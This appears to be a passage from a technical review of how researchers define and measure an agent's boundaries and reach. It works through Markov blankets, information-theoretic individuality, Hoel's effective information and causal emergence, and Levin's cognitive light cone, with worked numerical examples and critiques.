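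Simple examples make this plausible. Suppose a lamp in a shop window turns red or green at random every second. One person inside the shop and another in the street each hold up a card with the colour the lamp had a second ago. Neither acts on the other, so the lamp is a blanket by the first definition. But their cards always match, and the lamp's present colour is unrelated to either card, so the second definition fails. Now suppose the person in the street tosses a coin every second, and the person inside copies the previous toss. The present toss and the present copy are independent, which satisfies the second definition, but the person in the street directly controls what the person inside does, so the first definition fails.

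In the first example, independence returns if one knows the lamp's whole history instead of just its present colour. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) likewise defines blankets over whole paths through time. This repairs the definition, but a researcher then needs a recording of the boundary, not just a snapshot.

Biehl and colleagues raise two more problems. Some later versions of the theory add an assumption that, together with the first definition, turns the system into a chain of external, sensory, active and internal states, in that order. The sensory states then don't act directly on the internal states, and the active states don't act directly on the external ones, so it is doubtful that the names fit. Also, Friston's conclusion that anything with a blanket appears to make inferences about its surroundings rests on a lemma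 that is false as originally stated. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether these arguments can be repaired. Their criticisms don't apply to simulated agents built to minimise expected free energy.

### Flames and very large systems

Raja and colleagues objected in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021) that some interesting systems have no blanket. Ramstead sets out the argument in *One person's modus ponens* (2022). The theory applies only to things with blankets, so it doesn't apply to those systems. Candle flames are a standard example, because the matter in a flame is always changing and its edge keeps moving.

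Ramstead accepts the logic but rejects the claim that such systems lack blankets, citing Dalton Sakthivadivel's proof about weak blankets, which let some direct influence through. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket. The index is zero for a perfect blanket and tends to zero as the number of variables grows. In very large systems, the probability of finding a blanket between two parts approaches 1.

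This may save the theory's generality, but it makes the blanket less useful as a measure of extent. If almost everything large has blankets almost everywhere, finding one does little to locate an agent. Ramstead also suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". On this reading, the state of the stomach is external to the brain, although the stomach is inside the body. A boundary between what tracks and what is tracked need not enclose a region of space.

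### Finding moving blankets in data

Beck and Ramstead agree that there are too many Markov blankets. Every particle has one at every moment, and so does any length of a burning fuse. The usual remedy was to require that the same matter stay inside the blanket, but this excludes flames and living creatures while still admitting the length of fuse. They instead use Occam's razor to choose the possible division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

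The input to their algorithm is a recording of many small elements over time, such as the temperature and fuel at each point of a fuse. The user also decides how many objects to allow and how many variables may describe each one. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Give each element, at each moment, probabilities of belonging to the environment, to an object's boundary or to its inside.
2. Summarise all the elements with the same label by a few large-scale variables.
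3. Allow the inside and the environment to interact only through the boundary, and forbid an element to pass from one to the other without first joining the boundary.
4. Revise the labels to fit the large-scale variables, then the variables to fit the labels, and repeat until they settle.
5. Adjust the rules by which the variables and labels change, and return to step 4.

Beck and Ramstead did at least ten runs per system, each with 50 passes through the data. They kept the run that scored highest for fitting the data without needless complexity.

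The new algorithm was tested on four simulations, the first of which was Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An earlier algorithm for static blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball, no matter how the balls moved. The new one most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment, with balls briefly joining the boundary at each impact. Its second most common result made the resting balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both results match ways people see the toy, but they give the object different extents.

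The burning fuse gave the best result for measuring extent. After training on 200 simulated flames, the algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. The labels moved with the flame, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. The labels therefore give the flame a position and a length at every moment, even though no piece of fuse belongs to it for long. Some runs produced stranger labellings, such as the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these had lower scores.

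The other two tests show that an "object" in this sense need not be a thing with a size. The third system was the Lorenz attractor, a single point that loops chaotically around two centres. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. In the fourth system, simulated particles gathered into something like a cell. The algorithm was allowed up to eleven objects and found five: a disordered state, and early and late forms of both the membrane and the nucleus. It treated the membrane as a new object once its shape and motion had changed, so it didn't follow one individual through its development.

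The researcher must still make many choices, including what to record, how many objects to allow and how complex each may be. This version also assumes that the large-scale variables obey linear equations and that the labels change independently of them. Beck and Ramstead say that it divides systems sensibly, but that these assumptions make it unreliable for prediction. They claim only that good labels make a system easier to predict and describe, not that the labels have metaphysical significance.

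### Where a system best predicts its own future

A rival approach starts from what holds an individual together instead of what separates it from everything else. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. An arbitrary cube of air has a blanket, but its state now says little about the state of the same air in an hour, so it is hardly an individual. If S_n is the present state of the system and E_n that of its environment, they define three quantities:

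- organismal individuality, A* = I(S_{n+1} ; S_n)
- colonial individuality, A = I(S_{n+1} ; S_n | E_n)
- environmental determination, nC = I(S_{n+1} ; E_n | S_n)

The first is predictive information over one step, and the last is the transfer entropy from the environment to the system, computed from one past state of each. The table gives their values in bits for two-state systems.

| System | A* | A | nC |
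|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its state nine times in ten, whatever happens outside | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Copies a fresh coin toss at every step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses its state whenever a coin lands heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weathervane copying a wind that changes one step in a hundred | 0.919 | 0 | 0.081 |

The weathervane has the highest organismal score, A*, although it contributes nothing to its own future and only follows a slow wind. Krakauer and colleagues would count its match with the wind as adaptation, since an organism that has absorbed the regularities of its surroundings also shares information with them. But a weathervane hasn't adapted to anything, so A* has to be read together with A.

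To find a boundary, one moves variables from the environment into the system and checks whether prediction improves. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of an animal. Adding its metabolism to its motor system should make its behaviour much easier to predict, while adding a second animal's limbs should not. The individual is the largest set of variables for which adding more does not improve prediction.

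Krakauer and colleagues point out that neither A* nor A can fall when the system grows. They conclude that a precise boundary requires a penalty for size, but they don't propose one. A penalty may not be enough, because adding an unrelated clock to an animal raises A* by all the information the clock carries about its own future, and a good clock's present state predicts its future state almost perfectly.

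*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter criterion for groups of species in simulated ecosystems. A group is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding any other species makes the prediction worse. Plain mutual information can't be used as the score because adding species never lowers it.

Searching for the best boundary also takes a lot of computation. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. That is 30 ways for the five messengers and about 10¹⁵ for 50 variables. The researcher must also choose the variables and the length of a time step, since any regularities may vanish over very short or very long steps. Another proposal is to choose the scale by how strongly causes act at that scale.

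The boundary may also change over time. *Community First Theory* applies related measures to dividing *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Early on, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. When the community had eight cells, the futures of 27% of the cells depended almost entirely on their own state, although these cells still shared information with their siblings. Some of the coupling returned before the next division. These results suggest that an individual's extent can shrink from a group to a single cell and partly grow back within one division cycle.

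Finally, no measure of information content can separate two exact copies of the same thing, because each copy fully determines the other. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) separates them by disturbing one. This changes that copy's future but not the other's, so they count as two individuals even though their undisturbed behaviour is identical.

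## Effective information and the scale at which causes act

A clear boundary around an agent does not settle whether its causal power belongs to its parts or to the whole. When a person signs a trust deed, one can describe the cause as a decision, as brain activity or as the motion of atoms. If only the atoms cause anything, the decision is at best a convenient summary. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way to compare such descriptions. They argued that causal relationships can be stronger in a coarse-grained description, which groups a system's detailed states into fewer, larger ones, than in the detailed description. If they are right, an agent's influence has a natural scale, and anyone measuring its reach should look for causes and effects at that scale.

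### Setting every state equally often

Their measure, effective information, came out of Tononi's research on consciousness. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, applies it to a system with n states that moves from one to the next with fixed probabilities. An experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, at least in imagination, and sees which state follows:

EI = I(S_t ; S_{t+1}), with p(do(S_t = s)) = 1/n for every state s

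The result depends on three things:

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

determinism = 1 − H(S_{t+1}|S_t) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(S_{t+1}) / log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state has one certain successor and 0 if the next state is completely random, so low determinism makes it hard to tell what a state will cause. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor and 0 if the successors cover all the states evenly. When degeneracy is high, it is hard to tell which state caused the present one.

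The factor log₂ n makes effective information higher for more detailed descriptions, other things being equal. A switch that controls a lamp perfectly has 1 bit of effective information, and a dial with 256 positions, each with its own brightness, has 8 bits. A coarse-graining always lowers log₂ n, so it can raise effective information only if determinism minus degeneracy rises by a larger factor.

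### Four states described as two

One of Hoel's examples has four states. From any of states 1 to 3, the next state is equally likely to be any of those three, while state 4 always leads to itself. The states could be the places where a dog spends its day. If it is in one of the three rooms of a house, it is equally likely to be in any of them an hour later, but if it is shut in the garden shed, it stays there.

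If someone puts the dog in each of the four places equally often, it is also equally likely to be in each place an hour later, so H(S_{t+1}) is 2 bits. If the dog starts in the shed, there is no uncertainty about where it will be, and if it starts in a room, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The average over the four starting places is 1.189 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits. Grouping the three rooms into one state, "house", raises the effective information to 1 bit, because the house always leads to the house and the shed to the shed.

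| System | Determinism | Degeneracy | log₂ n | Effective information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, four places | 0.406 | 0 | 2 | 0.811 |
| Dog, house or shed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four states, each leading to a different one | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Four states, all leading to the same one | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Four states, every move random | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Causal emergence is the increase in effective information from the detailed description to the coarse one, here 0.189 bits.

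The increase can also come from lower degeneracy. Suppose a system has eight states, and the first seven all lead to state 1 while the eighth leads to itself. Nothing is random, but the detailed description has only 0.544 bits of effective information because seven different causes have the same effect. Grouping those seven into one state again gives 1 bit. In Hoel's larger example, a noiseless network of six logic gates, the best grouping raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits.

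### Where the extra bits come from

Empowerment uses the best distribution of actions, whereas effective information uses the uniform one. The uniform distribution understates control when many actions have the same consequences, as with the agent that had 100 actions. This difference accounts for the whole increase in the dog example. If someone puts the dog in the shed half the time and in the kitchen the other half, the dog's next location gives 1 bit of information about the choice, which is the capacity of the detailed channel.

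The shortfall grows with the number of interchangeable states. The table shows what happens if the house has more rooms.

| Number of places, including the shed | Effective information, all places | Effective information, house or shed | Capacity, all places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.811 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.544 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 1 | 1 |

In a house with 999 rooms, the detailed places seem to have almost no causal power when judged by effective information, but anyone who can move the dog controls its future exactly as well as before.

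Here, both descriptions carry the same amount of information if they use the same distribution. If the dog starts in each of the four places equally often, it is in the house three-quarters of the time, and "house or shed" carries H(0.25), or 0.811 bits, the same as the full detail. If it starts in the house half the time and in the shed half the time, both descriptions carry 1 bit. In other systems the coarse description may carry less, but it can never carry more, because of the data processing inequality.

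The connection with channel capacity is central to Hoel's theory, in which a coarse description works like one of Shannon's error-correcting codes. Suppose someone uses the dog to send a message of twelve binary digits. If each place stands for two digits, the message takes six steps but arrives full of errors, whereas if "house" and "shed" stand for one digit each, it takes twelve steps and arrives intact. Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest effective information that any choice of model can achieve. A researcher can group states, leave some out or hold part of the system fixed, and the more such choices there are, the closer the causal capacity comes to the channel capacity, which it never exceeds. Hoel also shows that causal emergence is impossible in symmetric systems, where the uniform distribution already achieves channel capacity.

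So if causal power means influence capacity, the result doesn't support the claim that the larger scale has more of it. The detailed description already includes that capacity. The coarse description is useful because it reveals the capacity to someone who tries every option equally often.

### Disputes over what the increase means

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, called the increase a "normalization issue". Effective information is calculated with a uniform distribution over the detailed states, then with a different uniform distribution over the groups. Aaronson would require the distribution over the groups to be derived from the one over the detailed states, which makes the increase disappear. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory.

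Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, defend equal weighting more fully. They argue that to find out what a light switch does, one compares "up" with "down", as in a randomised trial, without weighting each position by how many arrangements of atoms produce it. This is a good reason to weight the two positions equally, but a weaker reason to weight every arrangement of atoms equally in the detailed description. Weighting the arrangements equally gives the detailed description a low score, which the switch-level description then exceeds.

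Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, questions whether the increase is causal. Nobody can put the dog in the house without putting it in some particular room, so every intervention at the large scale is also one at the small scale. If the large scale had extra causal power, something extra should happen at the small scale, but nothing does. Dewhurst concludes that effective information measures how well a description explains and predicts. The measure can still pick out an objective pattern, because the system's behaviour determines which groupings make prediction easier.

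Another problem arises when the states in a group have different consequences, unlike the three rooms in the dog example. Suppose a description groups two positions of a dial, one of which turns a lamp on and the other off. The instruction "set the dial to this group" is then ambiguous. Hoel resolves such cases by averaging over the members of a group with equal weight, but giving one position more weight changes the result. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object to this ambiguity in *Causal Emergence*. They also show that the order in which one drops variables from a model and groups states can change the result. They argue that an account of causes at several scales should avoid both problems.

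The grouping with the highest effective information may not describe the system well. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that later methods also require the large-scale states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

Quantities that vary continuously raise a more practical difficulty, because no uniform distribution covers an infinite range. Liu, Yuan and Zhang (2024), in *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, therefore limit interventions to an interval of width L. If each hour's temperature is the last hour's multiplied by a, plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, then

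EI = log₂ [ |a| L / (σ √(2πe)) ]

With a = 1 and σ = 1 degree, the effective information is about 2.3 bits over a range of 20 degrees and 3.3 bits over 40. The room is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the range the researcher chose. Liu and colleagues remove L by dividing the score by the number of variables and comparing two scales with the same L. This gives a usable measure of causal emergence but doesn't measure the absolute strength of a cause.

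### Dividing causation among the scales

Hoel revised the theory to answer some of these objections. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, starts from two "causal primitives". The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is P(e|c), the probability of the effect given the cause. Its necessity is 1 − P(e|not c), where the second term is the probability of the effect when the system starts in some other state. Determinism generalises sufficiency, and 1 − degeneracy, which Hoel calls specificity, generalises necessity. The new score for a scale is

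CP = determinism + specificity − 1

This is effective information divided by log₂ n, so a description no longer scores higher just for having more states. The theory no longer selects a single best scale. Instead, it uses a path from the most detailed description to coarser ones and assigns each step the resulting increase in CP.

For the dog, one path first groups two of the rooms and then adds the third.

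| Description | CP | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate places | 0.406 | 0.406 |
| Two rooms grouped, the third room, the shed | 0.579 | 0.174 |
| House or shed | 1 | 0.421 |

The detailed scale keeps its contribution, whereas in the first version of the theory "house or shed" would have replaced it. Hoel also uses the entropy of the increases to measure how widely they are spread over the steps. Two steps with equal increases would give 1 bit, and the dog's path gives 0.87. Hoel compares two eight-state systems. The spread is 1.67 bits in the one where the last grouping dominates and 2.07 bits in the one where intermediate groupings matter more.

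Some systems show causal emergence under the revised theory but not under the first. Suppose a house and a barn each have four rooms, and the dog moves at random within whichever building it is in. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight rooms and the two buildings, but CP rises from 0.33 for the rooms to 1 for the buildings.

Hoel says that the revised theory no longer needs the uniform distribution to detect causal emergence. In the original dog example, this is true even under Aaronson's condition. If the dog starts in each of the four places equally often, both descriptions carry 0.811 bits, but CP is 0.406 for the four places and 0.811 for "house or shed", because the same information is divided by 2 bits for the first and by 1 bit for the second. CP therefore measures how efficiently a description expresses causal relationships. Greater efficiency is an advantage for somebody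 choosing a model, but it gives the agent no additional influence.

Someone has to choose the path, so Jansma and Hoel extend the calculation to every possible grouping. Four states have 15 groupings and eight have 4,140. A grouping contributes only the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP of any finer grouping below it. In one six-state system, the detailed description has a CP of 0.63. Grouping the states into suitable pairs raises it to 0.84, while another grouping of the same size lowers it to 0.13. The contributions need not add up to the total. Each of the three ways to group two of the dog's rooms adds 0.174, which brings the sum to about 1.35, although CP can't exceed 1. The method also needs every transition probability in advance, and the largest networks that Jansma and Hoel analysed had 40 states.

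### The same effect in other measures

Causal emergence also appears in measures of causation other than effective information. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) calculated more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields at a detailed and a coarse scale in a simple model, under several assumptions about which interventions to compare. Every measure showed causal emergence in some cases, and effective information was the most conservative. In systems with no uncertainty at the detailed scale, the coarse description usually scored lower.

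The philosopher Ellery Eells, for example, measured a cause by how much it raises the probability of its effect. This increase equals sufficiency + necessity − 1. The dog moves to the bedroom with probability 1/3 from the kitchen and 2/9 on average from the other three places, so the score for the move from kitchen to bedroom is 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9. The score for "house" leading to "house" is 1.

This shows that the effect isn't peculiar to one formula, but it doesn't amount to a dozen independent confirmations. Comolatti and Hoel themselves found that the measures combine the same two ingredients, and that some are identical under different names. The coarse score is also for an easier task, predicting that the dog will be in the house rather than which room it will be in.

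### A proposed peak at middle scales

If causes are strongest at some scale, it would help to know where to look. Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*, proves a theorem that puts the peak at a middle scale for systems on a grid whose parts affect only their neighbours. The researcher divides the grid into square or cubic blocks of side ℓ, sets the average state of each block, and measures how much information the setting carries about the block's average one step later. The theorem has these assumptions:

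- The intervention fixes only a block's average and leaves its cells otherwise independent and random.
- The strength of a block's response, s_ℓ, falls towards zero as blocks get larger, and faster than ℓ^(−d/2), where d is the number of dimensions.
- The noise in a block's average has a variance proportional to 1/ℓ^d, because random fluctuations cancel out over many cells.

The information per block is then at least

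½ log₂(1 + C s_ℓ² ℓ^d)

where C is a constant. Larger blocks have less noise but respond more weakly. In two dimensions, if s_ℓ were e^(−ℓ/10), the expression would peak at blocks 10 cells wide. Strictly, this is a peak in a lower bound, which Chen treats as strong evidence of a peak in effective information itself before giving a more formal proof.

Most of the argument depends on the second assumption. Chen derives it from the finite speed at which influence travels, but the intervention sets every part of the block at once, so influence doesn't have to cross the block. In a grid of cells that each keep their state nine times in ten and reverse it otherwise, blocks of every size respond equally strongly, and the bound rises without a peak. The theorem is therefore informative only about systems in which large blocks respond more weakly, which local interaction doesn't guarantee.

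Chen tested the prediction in two simulations on grids of 64 by 64 cells. In a model of magnetic spins, effective information per block rose from 0.03 bits for single cells to 1.46 for blocks 16 cells wide, then fell to 1.08 for blocks of 32, the only larger size tested. In a model of 400 agents that communicate by leaving marks, as ants do, it peaked at 0.86 bits for blocks 8 cells wide, compared with 0.76 at a width of 2 and 0.75 at 16. Each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.05, so the second peak is weak evidence.

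This is the closest effective information comes to giving a length. Setting a region 16 cells wide gives the most reliable control of that same region, but this width doesn't show how far the effects spread.

### Emergence without interventions

Researchers usually can't set a brain or a flock to each of its states. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, offer a method that works on recorded data. They object that the uniform distribution used in effective information gives weight to transitions a system may never make, and that the exact transition probabilities are seldom known. Effective information therefore measures neither exerted influence nor influence capacity.

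Rosas and colleagues also make a different comparison. Hoel compares a coarse description with the complete detailed one, while they compare a feature of the whole with the separate parts. A feature V is emergent in their sense if it predicts something about the future that no single part predicts. A sufficient test is whether

Ψ = I(V_t ; V_{t'}) − Σ_j I(X_t^j ; V_{t'})

is above zero, where t' is a later time and X^j is the j-th part.

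Suppose two switches change at random, except that nine times in ten they preserve whether they match. Knowing the state of only one switch doesn't help predict whether they will match next. Knowing whether they match now provides 0.531 bits of information about whether they will match next, so Ψ is 0.531 bits. Knowing the states of both switches predicts this equally well, so the result is consistent with both reductionism and the data processing inequality.

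In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, Rosas and colleagues made moving patterns collide and waited 1,000 steps. With V as the types of pattern present, Ψ was 0.58 bits. They also used recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain, with V as the wrist position that a decoder inferred from the signals. Ψ was 1.275 at an interval of 8 milliseconds, and V passed the test at intervals up to about 0.2 seconds.

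The test can miss emergence because, if many parts carry the same information, the sum counts it repeatedly and Ψ may be negative. On observed data, unrecorded common causes can also distort the result, as they can with transfer entropy. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that the test also requires the researcher to propose a V, although the underlying definition doesn't depend on any particular coarse-graining.

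*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) connects the two approaches by splitting effective information, still under uniform interventions, into what each part causes alone and what the parts cause only together. On this account, coarse-graining can turn the joint effects into the effects of a single large-scale variable, such as whether the switches match.

### Learning in models of gene networks

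Levin's group has connected causal emergence with learning. In associative conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly pairs a neutral stimulus with one that triggers a response, until the neutral stimulus triggers the response on its own, as Pavlov did with his dogs. In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin reported that conditioning increased causal emergence in mathematical models of gene regulatory networks, in which genes raise or lower one another's activity.

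The result is relevant to Levin's view that even simple living systems can act as integrated wholes. It does not establish that reach increased, because a network can become more integrated without affecting anything further away or pursuing a larger goal. The size of any increase in integration also depends on the measure. In the house and barn example, one version of causal emergence was zero and the other was 0.67.

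### A scale of description

Suppose a ship moves at random each month among three Pacific ports, unless it is in a dry dock in Norway, where it stays. Its transition probabilities are the same as the dog's, so effective information is again 0.811 bits for the four places and 1 bit for "at sea or in dock", although the ship's places are thousands of kilometres apart and its steps last a month instead of an hour. The calculation uses only the probabilities. It identifies a scale of description, meaning a choice of which differences to ignore, and the researcher has to supply the distances and durations.

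## Attempts to compute the cognitive light cone

Effective information identifies a scale of description but contains no distances or durations. Levin's cognitive light cone has space and time as its axes, but no rule for calculating where its edge lies. It also concerns an agent's goals rather than its influence.

### Levin's original proposal

Levin places the boundary around the most distant events, in time and space, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. In the diagram, the horizontal axis combines the three dimensions of space, and the vertical axis is time, with memory below the present and anticipation above it. The tick, the dog and the human therefore differ in memory as well as foresight. As a rough judgement rather than a measurement, a tick remembers almost nothing, a dog remembers a good deal, and humans have memories lasting about a hundred years.

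Boundaries can also overlap. A swarm, the animals in it, their organs and their cells each have their own, so one body contains many.

Levin applies the idea mainly to cancer. Healthy cells exchange signals through gap junctions, channels between neighbouring cells, and together they build and maintain organs. Levin proposes that when a cell loses this contact, its boundary shrinks in space from the whole body to its own surface, and in time from decades to perhaps a year. The cell then treats the rest of the body as its surroundings, so on this view it has a smaller self than a healthy cell but is no more selfish.

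If the idea is right, disturbing electrical communication between cells should be enough to trigger cancer, and restoring it should suppress cancer. Levin cites experiments on tadpoles in which changing the voltage of some cells made genetically normal pigment cells spread like a cancer, and others in which changing the voltage stopped human cancer genes from causing tumours. These results are good evidence that electrical signals matter, but weaker evidence for a shrinking boundary, because nobody measured one and the results would be much the same if the signals simply restrained cell growth. Cancer also shows that influence can reach much further than goals, since a cell whose goals extend no further than itself can help to kill a person.

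Levin says this semi-quantitative scheme needs much more work before anyone can apply it directly to animals, AI or artificial life. One reason is that identifying a system's goals takes experiments, especially if the system is unfamiliar.

### How the definition has changed

Later papers give slightly different definitions of the cone. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define it as the scale of the goal state that a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, define it as the region of space and time in which states can motivate corrective action. They add that an agent can pursue a goal it will never achieve, as a political organisation might pursue a just society. If a person saves for their grandchildren in a bank that is certain to fail, their cone spans decades by the second definition but may not by the first.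 The second definition is closer to goal scale, while the first mixes goal scale with influence capacity. Levin and others have also drawn separate cones for what an agent can affect and what it cares about.

The axes have changed too. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) let the cone measure the size of goals "in space/time or in other spaces". The other spaces are problem spaces, the sets of states through which a system moves towards a preferred one. A cell that adjusts its genes moves through a space of possible gene activities, and an axolotl regrowing a leg moves through a space of possible body shapes. Pezzulo and Levin also add dimensions for the complexity of goals, the variety of means available and the range of others the agent cares for. The dimensions needn't increase together. A honey bee, for example, can navigate to goals over a wide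 area but may have little foresight.

This broader cone covers more of biology, but its axes have no common unit. One can compare a bee with a person in metres, but distance in gene activity might mean the number of genes that change or the size of the changes, and neither converts into metres. Without a conversion, one can rank two cones only if they share the same axes and one is at least as large as the other on every axis. The operational criteria for agency are also still unsettled, according to López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) in *A Matter of Time*.

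### A simulated tissue that repairs itself

The work that comes closest to computing a cognitive light cone is from Levin's group. In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) simulated cells that needed energy to stay alive and studied how they could come to maintain a pattern as large as the whole tissue. They used the French flag problem, a classic task in developmental biology in which identical cells must form a blue, a white and a red stripe.

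Each cell on a grid contains some amount of a signalling chemical. A cell is red if the level is below 5, white between 5 and 10, and blue above 10, and all cells start blue. A small neural network, identical in every cell, controls the channels to the four neighbours and how much of the chemical passes through them. The network can also release a "stress" chemical or one that reduces stress, neither of which changes a cell's colour directly. Each cell uses energy at every step to stay alive, and receives energy according to how close its whole stripe is to being correct. An evolutionary algorithm evolved the networks for 250 generations, scoring each tissue by the percentage of its cells that had the right colour.

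In the example that Pio-Lopez and colleagues describe in most detail, 95.1% of the cells were correct by step 90, with four blue cells left in the red stripe. If those four cells are 4.9% of the tissue, it has about 81 cells. The average over 20 runs was 94.4%. The paper describes this as the share of runs that solved the problem, but 94.4% of 20 is not a whole number, so the figure makes sense as the share of correct cells.

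The tissue could also repair itself. When Pio-Lopez and colleagues turned two columns of the red stripe white at step 110, the stripe was red again within ten steps, although the tissue had never been tested beyond step 100 during evolution. When they turned the whole red stripe white, the tissue did not recover and died by step 200. When they left the tissue alone for 1,000 steps, the pattern sometimes drifted and then corrected itself. The average score over 20 of these runs was 87.7%.

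To see how signals spread, they calculated transfer entropy, the improvement in prediction described earlier, from each cell's stress to its neighbours' colours. The tissue's total began to rise at step 55, reached almost 300 bits at step 59 and later fell to about zero. Transfer entropy from a cell's stress to its own colour was much lower, which suggests that stress acted mainly as a signal between cells. Between stripes, transfer entropy was at first mostly from red to white, peaking at 250 bits, and then from white to red, peaking at about 450 bits.

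The size of these totals means little. The figures for stripes are sums over every pair of cells, or 729 pairs if each stripe has 27 cells. A set of 27 cells that can each be one of three colours has at most 43 bits of entropy, so the sum probably counts the same information many times. Cells in a stripe also depend on the same energy reward, which could act as a common cause.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues got better evidence that stress mattered by holding it at zero, which lowered the average score from 94.4% to 67.3%. However, they had picked this tissue for analysis because its stress signals behaved most like those in biology. It was the only one of ten successful tissues that died without stress, and three others scored better without it.

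The simulation shows that signals between neighbours can help to maintain a pattern many cells wide, but it does not measure the size of the goal. The researchers calculated the transfer entropy from stress between cells one place apart, and that distance would have been the same for a flag of any size. They also knew the goal in advance, because they had rewarded the flag pattern and supplied each cell's network with the difference between the size of its patch and the size of a full stripe. The repair tests come closest to recovering the flag's size from the tissue's behaviour, because they show which departures from the pattern the tissue corrects.

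*Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* reports a distance measured in a simulated embryo whose cells move towards target positions. At the first step of development, a cell displaced others up to an average of 30 units away if cells shared stress, and 5 units away if they didn't. The paper discusses this distance in terms of the cognitive light cone, but it is a measure of influence and would be the same if no cell had a goal. The "spatiotemporal causal footprint" in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) also describes influence, namely how an agent's exchanges with its environment change what happens there, taking into account everything already under way.

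### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a number for intelligence, which they understand, following William James, as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. They describe a problem by its possible states, the available moves, the forbidden moves, a way to score states, and a horizon H, the number of steps the system looks ahead. Search efficiency is then

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

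Here τ_agent is the average amount of resources the agent uses to reach its goal, and τ_blind is the average amount a random walk with the same moves uses. K is 0 for an agent no better than chance, and it rises by 1 for each tenfold reduction in τ_agent relative to τ_blind.

Their first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that can follow a chemical trail for 100 micrometres in about 100 seconds. They estimate how long a randomly moving cell would take to cover the same distance by dividing the distance squared by a motility coefficient of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. K is therefore about 2.2 to 2.3.

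The second example is a flatworm in water containing barium chloride. The worm's head disintegrates, but by day 37 the worm has grown a new one that tolerates the poison. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity in the new head. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed to change one particular set of ten transcripts, out of 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

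They call this estimate conservative, but it depends heavily on the number ten. The table repeats the calculation with smaller sets.

| Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21 |

The worm is the same in every row. The calculation also assumes that only one set of genes would work. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the random baseline, but argue that using K at least requires researchers to state their assumptions.

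Even a perfect estimate of K wouldn't give the size of a cone, because K doesn't depend on scale. If a robot crosses a table and a ship crosses an ocean, each a hundred times faster than a random walk, both have a K of 2. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider this an advantage, since they want to compare amoebas with worms and brains.

The horizon H looks more promising, but they derive it from physical delays instead of behaviour. For the amoeba, they use the third of a second that the chemical takes to diffuse across the cell, or about one step. For the worm, they use a six-hour phase in the division of its stem cells, or about 22,000 steps of one second. Both goals take much longer to reach, with the amoeba needing 300 times its horizon to get to the end of the trail and the worm about 150 times its horizon to grow a tolerant head.

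### Mapping what an agent corrects

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an algorithm that takes data about a system and returns its cognitive light cone. But the definition in Levin and Resnik suggests an experiment, since it equates the cone with the region where states can lead to corrective action, and they recommend perturbing a system to find out whether it is an agent. The following procedure is an illustration of how this could work, not an established method:

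1. Choose a variable that the agent may care about, such as the supply of food, and a range of distances d and delays τ.
2. For each combination, arrange for the variable to leave its usual value at distance d and time τ from now, and give the agent a way to find out.
3. Record whether the agent spends energy or time, or gives up a reward, to prevent or correct the change.
4. Repeat the trials without the disturbance, to see how often the agent would have done the same thing anyway.
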